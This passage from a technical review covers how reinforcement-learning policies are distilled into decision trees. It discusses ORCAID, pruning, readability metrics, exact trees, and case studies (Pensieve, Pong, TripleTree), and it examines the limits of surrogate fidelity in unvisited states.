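4. Repeat step 3 inside each group until one formula fits well enough, too few states remain, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Remove each feature that a leaf's formula can do without.
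5. Merge neighbouring leaves where a single formula fits both nearly as well as two did, and simplify the conditions that describe the merged region.
6. Let the result control the agent, collect the states where its action is far from the network's, and fit again with these states added, as in DAgger. Stop when the return gets worse or no such states turn up.

Two of these choices matter for a tree that is supposed to explain the network. Step 2 picks every cluster with the same probability, so a region the agent rarely enters can count as much as one where it spends most of its time. This protects the tree from drifting into states it has never seen, but the fit does not aim to minimize error on the states the network visits. With forces from −1 to 1, step 6 adds a state to the data only if the two actions differ by more than 1, half the range. The loop therefore corrects large errors that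 could ruin an episode, but not smaller ones.

For Mountain Car with continuous actions, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues show a model with only two rules. It uses three linear tests, called A, B and C here:

- if A, B or C holds, force = 0.8x + 0.4;
- if none of them holds, force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

Here x is the position and v is the velocity, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first formula always gives a value between 0.4 and 1.2, so the car pushes right. The second gives a value between −1.4 and −0.3, so the car pushes left. The three tests therefore determine the direction of the push, and the formulas determine only its strength, which makes the model easier to understand than it looks. The model performed as well as the network.

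Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give this model a size of 16, counting 5 weights in the tests, 6 references to tests in the two rules, and 5 numbers in the formulas. The count apparently leaves out the thresholds of the three tests, which a reader also needs. This model is only one example. Over nine runs (three networks, each copied three times), the models averaged a size of 24 and 98% of the network's return.

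The next table gives these averages for all nine tasks. "Error" is the mean squared error on test data, in thousandths, and "return" is the percentage of the network's return that the copy kept. The ordinary trees have axis-aligned splits and constant leaves, and they were also trained in a DAgger loop.

| Task | ORCAID: size | Error | Return | Ordinary tree: size | Error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
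| Mountain Car | 24 | 17 | 98% | 185 | 20 | 99% |
| Pendulum | 59 | 24 | 92% | 1,625 | 37 | 93% |
| Lunar Lander | 316 | 71 | 90% | 4,099 | 102 | 39% |
| Inverted Pendulum | 19 | 15 | 84% | 848 | 7 | 85% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 146 | 12 | 103% | 4,147 | 42 | 5% |
| Reacher (a two-part arm) | 457 | 3 | 80% | 3,328 | 7 | 56% |
| Swimmer | 62 | 59 | 90% | 2,384 | 58 | 95% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 720 | 51 | 89% | 4,238 | 56 | 17% |
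| Half Cheetah | 3,215 | 51 | 78% | 6,032 | 72 | 47% |

The models for Mountain Car, Pendulum, Inverted Pendulum and Swimmer are short enough to print on a page. The one for Half Cheetah is too long to read in practice, and it still loses about a fifth of the return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that their models don't grow exponentially in size with depth, but the Half Cheetah model roughly doubles with each added level, from 101 at depth 1 to 2,019 at depth 5.

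The sizes of the ordinary trees are somewhat inflated because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count every feature of the state toward each leaf's size, although the leaf's action is a constant. Under the definition they use for their own models, the Half Cheetah tree would have a size of roughly 4,000, not far above ORCAID's. The gap would remain large on the simpler tasks.

ORCAID's advantage is also more in the small size of its models than in their fidelity. Cubist, an older program that combines single-feature conditions with linear formulas, had a lower error on seven of the nine tasks and tied on one. Its models were larger on all nine, sometimes far larger. On Swimmer, its model had a size of 2,761 and an error of 36, compared with 62 and 59 for ORCAID's. Someone might reasonably prefer Cubist's model for learning exactly what the Swimmer network does, but would prefer ORCAID's for getting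 the general idea.

On Inverted Pendulum, a simpler model than either one in the main comparison worked. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues limited Cubist to one rule, it produced a linear formula of size 4 that kept 101% of the return, with an error of 17. ORCAID's model has nearly five times as many numbers, about the same error and a lower return. It seems worth checking whether one formula is enough before reading a tree.

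Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. On Pendulum at depth 3, replacing the formulas with constants lowered the return from 92% to 78%. Removing merging increased the model's size from 59 to 69 but hardly changed the return. At depth 4, removing merging increased the size more, from 92 to 130.

It is still unknown whether people find these models easier to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models as judges and did not test human readers. The judges strongly preferred ORCAID's rules to ordinary trees on the simpler tasks but were split on Hopper and Half Cheetah.

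One controller may need a larger tree than another for the same task. The ordinary trees above needed depth 5 for continuous Mountain Car and kept only 15% of the return at depth 1. Engelhardt and colleagues solved the same task with one-test trees, but they used a different network and collected states differently.

### Pruning

Instead of growing a small tree, one can grow a large one and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Before any pruning, the average returns were:

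| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain Car | −102 | −101 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 94 | 94 |
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −174 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 236 | 262 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On most tasks the trees nearly match the networks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which both have 17 features and six continuous actions, the trees earn about half as much as the networks. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably the cause. An earlier result is consistent with this. Bastani and colleagues grew a half-cheetah tree to 9,757 nodes, and it came close to its network, although that network earned less than half as much as the one in Ringer and Tokic's study. The number of features doesn't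 explain the gap by itself, since the Swimmer tree has eight features and earns no less than its network.

In LunarLander, the tree scores much higher than its network. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted, or adapted too closely to its training, and that the simpler tree generalized better. Another possible cause is that the network drew its actions at random while the tree always took the most probable one. Whatever the reason, the tree would be a good replacement for the network, but it would do little to explain why the network scores only 149.

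Ringer and Tokic compare three ways of pruning. One cuts off everything below a chosen depth. Another replaces a branch with a leaf if nearly all the recorded states there have the same action. The third, which they call Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, takes into account how the tree behaves when it runs:

1. Let the tree control the agent and count how often it passes through each node.
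2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return. Accept the cut if the return has not fallen by more than a set amount since the last accepted tree and is still above a fixed minimum.
4. If the return is too low, undo the cut, divide the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Continue until no more nodes can go, including those that failed earlier.

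In all three methods, the program follows every cut by merging neighbouring leaves that have the same action. This makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

On most tasks the return fell gradually as the trees shrank and then dropped sharply past some point. In one CartPole tree, the last round of pruning went from eight leaves to six with no loss. For Acrobot, pruning temporarily raised the return. The adaptive method did best on most tasks, which makes sense, as it is the only one that checks the return before accepting a cut. Its results on LunarLander with continuous actions were less orderly:

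| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 769 | 230.6 | 87.6% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree earns more than the 126-leaf tree and passes 200, the return at which the task counts as solved. Returns have standard deviations of about 90 to 165 across episodes, so small differences in the table mean little. But anyone who had stopped at 116 leaves because the return had collapsed would have missed a much better-performing tree about a quarter of the size.

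A more basic problem with using the adaptive method to explain a network is that it never compares the tree's actions with the network's. Given the six-leaf tree that reproduces the invented Mountain Car network exactly, the method would probably first remove the branches for the two thin strips, because the car is rarely in them and they barely affect the return. That would leave the one-test tree, which doesn't show that the network also uses the position.

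Pruning can instead be based on fidelity. After growing their trees, Green and Sheppard gathered fresh data and removed a set of leaves whenever their common ancestor predicted the network's estimates with less error. On CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, this either brought the trees' predictions closer to the network's or made a negligible difference. The effect on return was mixed or negligible. Pruning can therefore make a tree both smaller and more faithful when it removes leaves that have fitted noise.

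### Measuring how hard a policy is to read

Leaf count is a crude measure of readability. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a person needs only ten tests to find the action for one state, but has to read all 1,023 tests to know the whole policy. Simulatability covers both tasks, and Kohler and colleagues measure them separately, without human readers. They estimate the effort of working out one action by the time a computer takes to compute it, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the program's size in bytes.

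Both measures depend heavily on how somebody wrote the program. Kohler and colleagues therefore first "unfold" each policy, which means writing it out as a plain Python program without loops or operations on whole arrays. One of their linear policies for Mountain Car becomes three lines, with x for position and v for velocity:

- left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
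- right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the largest value. The program is tiny, but its meaning isn't obvious until one subtracts the third line from the first. Left then has a larger value than right when v < 0.044x + 0.013, which is another tilted version of the velocity rule. The middle line gives the largest value only when the car is already moving quickly to the right.

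Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same scores whatever their size, which can't be right. With unfolding, the easiest type depends on whether the measure is time or program size. Trees do better than neural networks on time because each decision follows only one path through the tree. On program size, a small network can do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

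These proxies have gaps. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but people find multiplying harder. A program's size also doesn't show whether its features are meaningful. Kohler and colleagues argue that their rankings agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than models with equations. That agreement supports using the time measure for broad comparisons between types of policy, but probably not for choosing between two particular trees.

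Kohler and colleagues then looked for the best balance between return and readability, and no type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise was a small neural network on LunarLander and a tree on the Atari game Pong. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 input features, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. However, the standard for solving a task was modest. The threshold for HalfCheetah was a return of 3,000, while the network that Ringer and Tokic copied earned 8,898.

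None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 features and 18 actions. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict how readable a good policy would be from facts about its task. The number of features was the most important predictor of program size and, by far, of computing time. Both results fit the growth in the table of columns above. But the largest trees had a size setting of only 128 nodes, and the largest networks had two layers of 16 units, so the failure on Seaquest leaves open whether a tree with a few thousand nodes would be enough.

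### Exact trees

For many networks, there is a tree that makes no errors. Chang and colleagues prove this for networks that choose from a list of actions and whose hidden units are ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so once we know which sums are positive, the network reduces to one linear formula per action. The tree therefore tests whether each unit's sum is positive, one unit at a time, starting with the first layer. Each test is oblique in the original features, because the earlier results determine whether each previous unit outputs its sum or zero. When no units are left to test, the tree compares the formulas for the actions. The program that builds the tree leaves out any branch that no state could reach.

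Every statement that is true of such a tree is true of the network in every state, and the path to a leaf gives conditions that really do guarantee the network's action. The problem is the size. Apart from a constant factor, Chang and colleagues bound the number of nodes by a product with one term for each hidden layer,

(width of the layer)^(number of features) / (number of features)!,

multiplied by 2 to the power of the number of actions. For a Mountain Car network with two layers of 64 units this comes to about 34 million. For a CartPole network with the same layers, it is about 2 trillion, because the number of features is in the exponent. These are upper limits, and the real trees can be far smaller. Chang and colleagues converted all their networks in under a minute each, including one for Mountain Car with two layers of 32 units. They did find that the CartPole trees grew faster,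 and they give the number of features as the likely reason.

Most of what is known about finding the smallest exact tree concerns tree ensembles, which are collections of trees that vote, rather than neural networks. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) looks for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as an ensemble for every possible input, and proves that the problem is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle with k conditions that may be impossible to satisfy together. Each condition gets a small tree that votes True if the condition holds, and another k − 1 trees always vote False, so True wins only if all k conditions hold. If the puzzle has no solution, the ensemble always outputs False and the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf. If it has one, the smallest tree must contain a True leaf. A fast way to find the smallest tree would therefore also solve such puzzles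 quickly, and nobody expects one to exist. As Vidal and Ferry explain, even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard. Networks are probably no easier, since a network can compute the same vote.

The smallest exact tree may also be unreadable. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), its depth can be as large as the sum of the depths of all the trees in the ensemble, so 100 trees of depth 3 could require a depth of 300. Many of its regions also contribute nothing to classifying actual data. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires exact agreement only in plausible regions, such as those that contain recorded data. For a controller, this would give a smaller tree but no guarantee about states far from the ones the controller visits.

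Exact trees can be very small when the controller is a finite table. Engineers sometimes compute a controller that provably meets its requirements and store it as a table of states with the actions allowed in each. A tree learner can split this table until all the states in each leaf have the same allowed actions. According to *dtControl 2.0* (2021), the resulting tree represents the controller exactly and does not generalize, because the table already covers every state. The learner still chooses its splits by rules of thumb, because finding the smallest tree is NP-complete here too.

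In *dtControl*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) tested several such learners on ten controllers. For five of the controllers, the smallest tree had fewer than ten tests. These very small trees came from a method that relies on the controller allowing several safe actions in the same state, a choice that neural networks don't offer. For example, if a cruise controller allows braking, coasting or accelerating in some state, all three are safe, and the learner can keep whichever one makes the tree simpler. The finished tree keeps the safety guarantee, but it no longer fully describes the original controller. A leaf containing only "coast" shows that the controller allows coasting there, but not that it rules out braking.

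## What the tree shows about the agent

A tree small enough to read supports several kinds of claim about the agent, such as which features affect its choices and where it switches from one action to another. These claims describe only the tree until someone tests them on the network, which often takes little effort.

### From a reading to a finding

**Features.** The easiest thing to see in a tree is which features its tests use. Software can also rank features by importance, usually by adding up how much each feature's splits lower the impurity, weighted by the share of recorded states that reach them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, ranked features this way for several Atari games, with the positions of game objects as inputs. In Freeway, the top feature is the chicken's vertical speed, which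 makes sense because the chicken has to cross a road. In Seaquest, the player should rescue divers, but none of the top features relates to them. Consistent with this ranking, when Kohler and colleagues watched the network play, it was fighting sharks, which the game rewards.

A feature can appear in a tree without being a plausible reason for the action. One test in the printed Seaquest tree subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's height. It is hard to see how that difference could be a reason to fire. CART presumably selected the test because it happened to separate the recorded actions.

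A tree can also omit a feature that the network uses. The depth limit may have excluded the feature, as it did position in the one-test tree for the invented Mountain Car network, or the feature may never have varied in the recordings. Kohler and colleagues dropped 118 of Seaquest's 172 features before growing a tree because their values stayed constant. Such a tree can't show what the network would do if one of those features changed.

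A feature can be tested by replacing only that feature in recorded states with values from other recorded states and querying the network after each change. The share of actions that change shows how much the network depends on the feature in those states. The result can differ for other states. For example, the invented network's actions don't depend on position at any speed above 0.005, so a test that uses only fast states would wrongly suggest that they never do.

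The test at the top of a tree is the single cut that best separates the recorded actions, so it depends on the mix of recorded states as well as on the network. A top test that keeps changing when the tree is regrown from several random selections of episodes isn't worth interpreting. If it stays the same, one can move states across its threshold, with all other features fixed, and see whether the network's actions change as the tree predicts.

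The leaves that share an action together describe the region where that action prevails. To check this, one can sample n states in the region from fresh episodes of the network and count those where it chooses another action. Each state should come from a different episode so that the states are independent. If the network deviated in a share p of the region's states, the chance of seeing no exceptions in the sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about p = 3/n. With 300 states and no exceptions, one can therefore be 95% confident that the network deviates in at most about 1% of the region's states.

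CART puts a threshold halfway between two neighbouring recorded values, so its exact position means little where the data are sparse. The point at which the network switches actions is easy to find by bisection. The search starts with two values of the feature at which the network acts differently, with the other features held fixed. Each step queries the network at the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the switch. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

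For the invented network, bisection between velocities −0.02 and 0.02 finds that the action switches at −0.005 when the position is −1.0 and at 0 when the position is −0.5. Two short searches are therefore enough to show that the switching point depends on position, which the one-test tree misses because its threshold is 0 everywhere. However, each search finds only one switching point, and a network may switch several times within the interval.

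**Asymmetries.** Some tasks, such as LunarLander, are symmetric between left and right. Mirroring a LunarLander state reverses the signs of the horizontal position, horizontal speed, tilt and rate of turn, and swaps the two leg sensors. In the mirrored state, a policy that treats both sides alike should fire the side engine equally hard in the opposite direction and leave the main engine unchanged. A tree can break this symmetry just because the recordings contain more landings from one side, or because CART had to choose between two equally good splits. Measuring the network's own asymmetry means comparing its actions in each recorded state and the mirror image, which takes two queries per state.

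### Metis and Pensieve

Streaming services cut a video into chunks a few seconds long and store each chunk at several bitrates. Chunks at a higher bitrate look sharper but take longer to download. Pensieve, published in 2017, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the bitrate of the next chunk from recent download speeds, the amount of video in the buffer and some other features.

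In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2020), Meng, Wang and colleagues extracted a tree from Pensieve with a tool called Metis. Metis collects and weights states much as VIPER does, then prunes the tree. Without pruning, the tree could have up to 1,000 leaves. Pruning it to 200 leaves reduced the quality of experience, a score for how good the viewing was, by less than 0.6%.

The top two layers of the tree test only the bitrate of the previous chunk and divide the states into four groups. Download speed, buffer level and download time appear lower down. Earlier hand-written controllers relied on the buffer and the predicted download speed, so the engineers saw the prominence of the last bitrate as new and redesigned the network around it.

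In the new design, the last bitrate connects directly to the output layer. Both designs can represent the same policies, but the new one is easier to train. After retraining, it scored an average of 5.1% higher than the original on test data. It also needed about 550,000 fewer training epochs to reach the same quality, which saved 23 hours.

The redesign shows that the last bitrate is useful for the task, but it doesn't establish that the old network relied on it. The last bitrate is the network's own previous action, and on a steady connection a network will often repeat its choice, so the previous action predicts the next one well. CART might therefore put it at the top of the tree even if the network based every choice on the download speeds and the buffer. Testing this would require changing only the last bitrate in recorded states and checking whether the network's chosen bitrate changes.

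Pensieve has six bitrates to choose from, but both the network and the tree rarely chose two of the middle ones, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. To test whether these bitrates were just never the best choice on the recorded connections, Meng and colleagues ran Pensieve on simulated connections with a constant speed. At 3,000 kilobits per second, the best policy is to choose 2,850 every time, and three older controllers settled on it. Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise, like the tree, switched between 1,850 and 4,300, which lowered the quality of experience.

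Counting the network's choices would have revealed the neglected bitrates without a tree, and other researchers had already reported them. The tree was more useful for fixing the problem. Retraining the network with a new reward could have taken days, with no guarantee of success. Instead, Meng and colleagues repeated the rare examples of these bitrates in the tree's training data until each bitrate made up about 1% of the data. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average. It is a better controller than the first tree, but it represents the network less accurately because it was trained to choose the neglected bitrates more often than the network does.

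### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down and tries to hit the ball past the other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Pong agents with concept bottlenecks, intermediate stages that contain only quantities people have names for. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The next computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network chooses the action from these relations, and VIPER then copies the network into a tree.

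Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one moment of a game and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to mostly ignore the ball.

The opponent's behavior explains this. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the paddle's height is a good stand-in for the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and measured a correlation of 99.6%. Kohler and colleagues reported 99.9%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

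An agent that chooses its moves based on the opponent's paddle has learned a shortcut. It relies on a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Surrogate trees have also exposed shortcuts in network traffic classifiers.

Delfosse and colleagues tested the suspicion on two altered versions of the game:

- In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible.
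- In LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its height no longer follows the ball's.

In NoEnemy, agents trained on the ordinary game did no better than random play, whether they were bottleneck agents or ordinary networks that read the screen's pixels. Saliency maps of the pixel networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that these networks were using the right information to play.

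The tree copied a different network with different inputs, so it is only a source of hypotheses about the pixel networks. The evidence about those networks comes from the altered games. NoEnemy shows that they rely on the opponent being visible, but not that they don't use the ball. Hiding the opponent's paddle produces frames unlike any in their training, and a network that uses both the ball and the paddle might fail as badly as one that uses only the paddle. LazyEnemy is a cleaner test because everything stays visible and only the link between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle breaks.

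Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining solved the problem for the bottleneck agents. The new agents could play NoEnemy, and they averaged 17.5 out of 21 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before.

Kohler and colleagues found the same dependence in a much smaller tree, which they write as a short program. Five of its six conditions concern the ball, its distance from the player's paddle, or both. The other one tests the opponent's height:

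```
player's height − ball's height ≤ −0.59?
 ├─ yes → further tests on the ball and this gap
 └─ no  → ball's horizontal position ≤ 0.05?
           ├─ yes → opponent's height ≤ 0.25?
           │         ├─ yes → move down
           │         └─ no  → move up
           └─ no  → further tests on the ball and this gap
```

The opponent therefore matters only when the ball is towards the opponent's side of the screen, and the distance between the player's paddle and the ball ranks first in importance. Even so, this one test made the program play worse in LazyEnemy. Kohler and colleagues changed only that line, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before and no longer did worse in LazyEnemy. The edit required no retraining, but it fixed only the program and left any dependence on the opponent in the original network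 unchanged.

In the ordinary game the original and edited programs are nearly interchangeable, so recordings of that game can't easily show which one describes the network. For a rough estimate, suppose the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle both follow a bell curve, and a policy switches actions at the average height. With a correlation of 99.6%, the two heights fall on opposite sides of the threshold in arccos(0.996)/π of states, or just under 3%. A surrogate that tests only the paddle could then reach 97% fidelity to a network that steers only by the ball.

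The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a tree may look sensible by testing the ball when the network it copies relies on the paddle. In the simplest case, enough data would favour the feature the network uses, since only that feature separates the actions perfectly. But if the tree is too small to copy the network exactly, neither feature fits perfectly, and the one that fits slightly better may not be the one the network uses.

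When two features move together in the data, a tree fitted to that data cannot by itself show which of them the network uses. To find out, one would shift the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball where it is, then do the reverse, and count how often the network's action changes each time. This means editing one number if the network takes object positions as input, but redrawing the frame or altering the game if it takes pixels. One could also run the network in LazyEnemy and see which of the two programs predicts its actions better.

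### Mirrored rules

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the rules from ORCAID, which pair a region of the state space with a linear formula for the action, to look for weaknesses in the original networks. Their test works as follows:

1. Pick a rule at random and reverse the sign of one feature's weight in its condition. The formula for the action stays the same.
2. Let the network control the robot, but override it with the formula wherever the reversed condition holds.
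3. Compare the return with that of the network alone. If it is significantly higher, the network was choosing badly in that region.

For example, the second joint angle has a weight of 0.7 in the only test of the swimmer model quoted earlier. The mirrored rule changes this weight to −0.7. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret the region where the original test holds as the part of the stroke that produces thrust, with the body folded one way. The mirrored region should then be the same part of the stroke with the second joint bent the other way.

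For each model they tried 25 such reversals, with 500 episodes for each and 1,500 for the network alone. They began with the smallest model and moved to a larger one only if they found no improvement. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one reversal significantly raised the return. They tested the ordinary trees in a similar way, with constant actions in place of formulas.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree |
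|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 89% | 100% |
| Inverted Pendulum | 33% | 22% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 50% | 17% |
| Reacher | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper | 100% | 100% |
| Half Cheetah | 100% | 38% |

The improvements were mostly small. On most tasks, the best improvement was between 2% and 10% of the network's return, and it was 15% to 17% on Inverted Pendulum. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left out Mountain Car and Pendulum because the networks were already optimal on those tasks.

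These rates are somewhat high, because every additional model size is another chance of a lucky result. With five sizes and a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, a network without any weakness would fail at least one test about 23% of the time if the tests were independent. The zeros for Reacher suggest that false alarms were rarer than that in practice. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also report rates for a single model size, averaged over four ways of choosing the rules and features. ORCAID's rate was 92% on Hopper (89% for the ordinary trees), 61% on Swimmer (56%), 38% on Inverted Double Pendulum (0%) and 14% on Half Cheetah (19%), so its advantage looks fairly modest except on Inverted Double Pendulum.

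The test doesn't require a faithful surrogate. On Hopper, even ORCAID models that divide the state space into only two parts revealed a weakness in 67% of runs. The network and the override both run in the real task, so a poor rule usually just wastes a test.

The reason for the weakness is less certain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suspect that the network has not fully learned the task's symmetry. But reversing one weight and keeping the formula does not mirror the swimmer, because a mirror image would reverse every left-right quantity at once, including the motor forces. A higher return therefore shows that the network can do better in that region, but a missed symmetry is only one possible reason for the weakness.

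### TripleTree

A tree that groups states only by action leaves out much about the agent. In the one-test Mountain Car tree, the leaf for pushing right contains both a car at rest just short of the flag, 14 steps from the end, and a car at rest in the valley, more than 100 steps from the end. The trees in *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) also group states by how much reward is still to come and by how the state is changing.

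TripleTree needs only an ordered record of states, actions and rewards, so it also works for agents that nobody can query. It attaches three labels to each recorded state: the action, the value (the discounted return from there on) and the change (the next state minus this one). It then scores a split by

Q* = θ_A · Q_A / I_A + θ_V · Q_V / I_V + θ_D · Q_D / I_D,

where A, V and D stand for action, value and change. Each Q is the amount by which the split lowers the impurity of that label, and each I is the label's impurity in the whole dataset, which puts the three on the same scale. For value and change, impurity means variance. The user sets the weights θ. With θ_V and θ_D at zero, the result is an ordinary surrogate tree.

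Each leaf contains a typical action, an average value and an average change. It also lists the share of visits that end with a move to each of the other leaves, and how long those visits last. A reader can see what the agent does in a region, how well it tends to do from there and where it usually goes next.

Because a TripleTree also predicts the value and the change in state, its tests show less reliably which features the policy uses. For the one-test Mountain Car policy, a TripleTree would split on position because position affects how many steps remain, even though the policy never uses it. Readers have to compare the actions on both sides of a split before concluding that the policy uses the feature.

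The three goals also trade off against each other when the number of leaves is limited. Bewley and Lawry tried a task in which a vehicle drives along a straight road, with position and speed as the features. When the goals were weighted equally, a tree with 200 leaves predicted actions almost as well as one grown for actions alone, but it predicted value noticeably worse than one grown for value alone.

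They then applied the method to a highly rated network for LunarLander with continuous actions, using 100,000 recorded states and a tree with 450 leaves. The main engine's behaviour changes sharply where the lander stops falling and starts rising, and again at a height of about 1. The agent behaves differently on the left and right even though the task is symmetric. It earns more and takes a straighter path when it approaches from the left. From the right it swings wider and sometimes misses the landing zone, then has to shuffle along the ground into position. The lander returns smoothly to upright when it tilts one way but tends to overshoot when it tilts the other.

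Some of this evidence comes from simulated paths. TripleTree draws one by finding the most probable chain of leaves between a start and an end, then fitting a line through them that follows the average changes. The agent may never have flown such a path. Suppose every flight that enters leaf X from the left goes on to Y, and every flight that enters from the right goes on to Z. If both kinds of flight are equally common, the tree gives each exit a probability of one half, so a simulated path can enter from the left and leave towards Z, even though no flight does this.

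The asymmetry that Bewley and Lawry report is therefore a strong lead. Anyone with access to the agent can check it by starting real flights from pairs of mirrored states and comparing the paths and returns.

### Distal explanations

TripleTree can show that one region usually follows another, but not whether being in the first made the second possible. People often explain an action by what it makes possible later. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of what the agents were doing. The explanations mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one.

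Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes C, an opportunity chain. For example, water from a storm enables somebody to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In an explanation of an agent, the later action B is the "distal" (remote) action.

The method combines three models. A decision tree represents the agent's policy and provides the conditions for the current action. A causal model links actions to their effects and to the agent's goals. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns which later action an earlier one enables. If a user asks why the agent builds a supply depot in StarCraft II, such a system might answer that the agent has fewer than two depots, that a depot lets it build a barracks, and that the barracks will train soldiers to attack the enemy base. An ordinary surrogate tree would give only the number of depots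 as the reason.

In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, people predicted the agent's actions better and were more satisfied with these explanations than with two simpler kinds.

Each part of such an explanation needs its own check. Querying the agent with one depot and with two shows whether the number of depots affects its choice. Letting it play on shows how often a barracks follows. Preventing it from building any depots tests whether the game requires a depot for a barracks. Even if all of this holds, the agent may not build the depot in order to get a barracks, since it could have learned only that early depots tend to precede reward.

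## Unvisited states and rival trees

A decision tree gives an action for every possible state, including states far from anything in its training data. It also doesn't show the other trees that would have fitted the same data almost as well. A tree can therefore mislead its reader even if its measured fidelity is close to 100%.

### Labels without data

The six-leaf tree that reproduces the invented Mountain Car network uses a single leaf to assign the action "push left" to all states with velocity below zero and position at or above −0.8. The leaf includes position 0.4 with velocity −0.06, where the car is moving fast down the right-hand hill. No car that starts at rest in the valley can reach that state. To be moving left at position 0.4, the car must have turned round before the flag at position 0.5, where the episode ends. Even if the engine pushes left all the way down from the turn,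 the car passes position 0.4 at a speed of at most about 0.018.

A twin of this network could behave identically except when the position is above 0.3 and the velocity is below −0.04, where it pushes right instead of left. The car never enters that corner of the state space from ordinary starts, so both networks produce identical recordings, and CART grows the same tree from them. The tree fits both networks equally well in the recorded states. In the corner, which takes up 3.6% of the rectangle of states, it can match only one of them, and recordings from ordinary starts can't show which.

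The tree's label in that corner is therefore a guess. CART extends a leaf until it meets another leaf's threshold or the edge of the state space, and the finished tree doesn't show where the data stopped. The twin is fairly realistic, since the deep Q-network that Engelhardt and colleagues copied pushes right in much the same situation.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found the same thing in trained networks. They trained 100 networks on the same data, with different random starting weights, to drive a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A program then worked out every state each network could reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically, although they were not all most sensitive to the same features.

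Gross and colleagues gave five of these networks longer tasks. All five complete five jobs with certainty. With seven jobs, two never finish, one always does, and the other two finish with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.94. A tree with 100% fidelity to one of the 82 networks in the five-job task has 100% fidelity to all of them, so it can't show which ones will fail on longer tasks. More generally, if somebody built a model to behave well on the sampled states, a tree's high agreement with the model on those states is no evidence about what the model does elsewhere.

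Rare states pose a similar problem because they hardly affect the fidelity score, as in the earlier example of a driving tree that never brakes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes a surrogate's overall error as an average of its errors in separate regions, weighted by each region's share of the tested states.

Burger measured this effect with simple surrogates, each meant to explain a classifier's output near one chosen point. Their mean squared error was 0.109 close to the chosen points and 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood. Only about 4% of the samples were close to the point, so the overall error mostly measured the fit outside the region the surrogate was meant to explain.

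People who read a tree to judge safety mostly want to know what the policy does in emergencies, when sensors are faulty, and in conditions absent from training. Ordinary recordings of a good policy contain few such cases.

Even where there are data, a single leaf may be fitted to only a few states. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees fitted to 100,000 recorded states with 50 features each. At depth 20, a tree has about 4,200 leaves, or 24 states per leaf on average. If we test such a leaf on 24 fresh, independent states and the tree and network agree on all of them, we can be 95% confident only that they disagree on less than about 12% of the leaf's states.

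### Noise, queries and marked leaves

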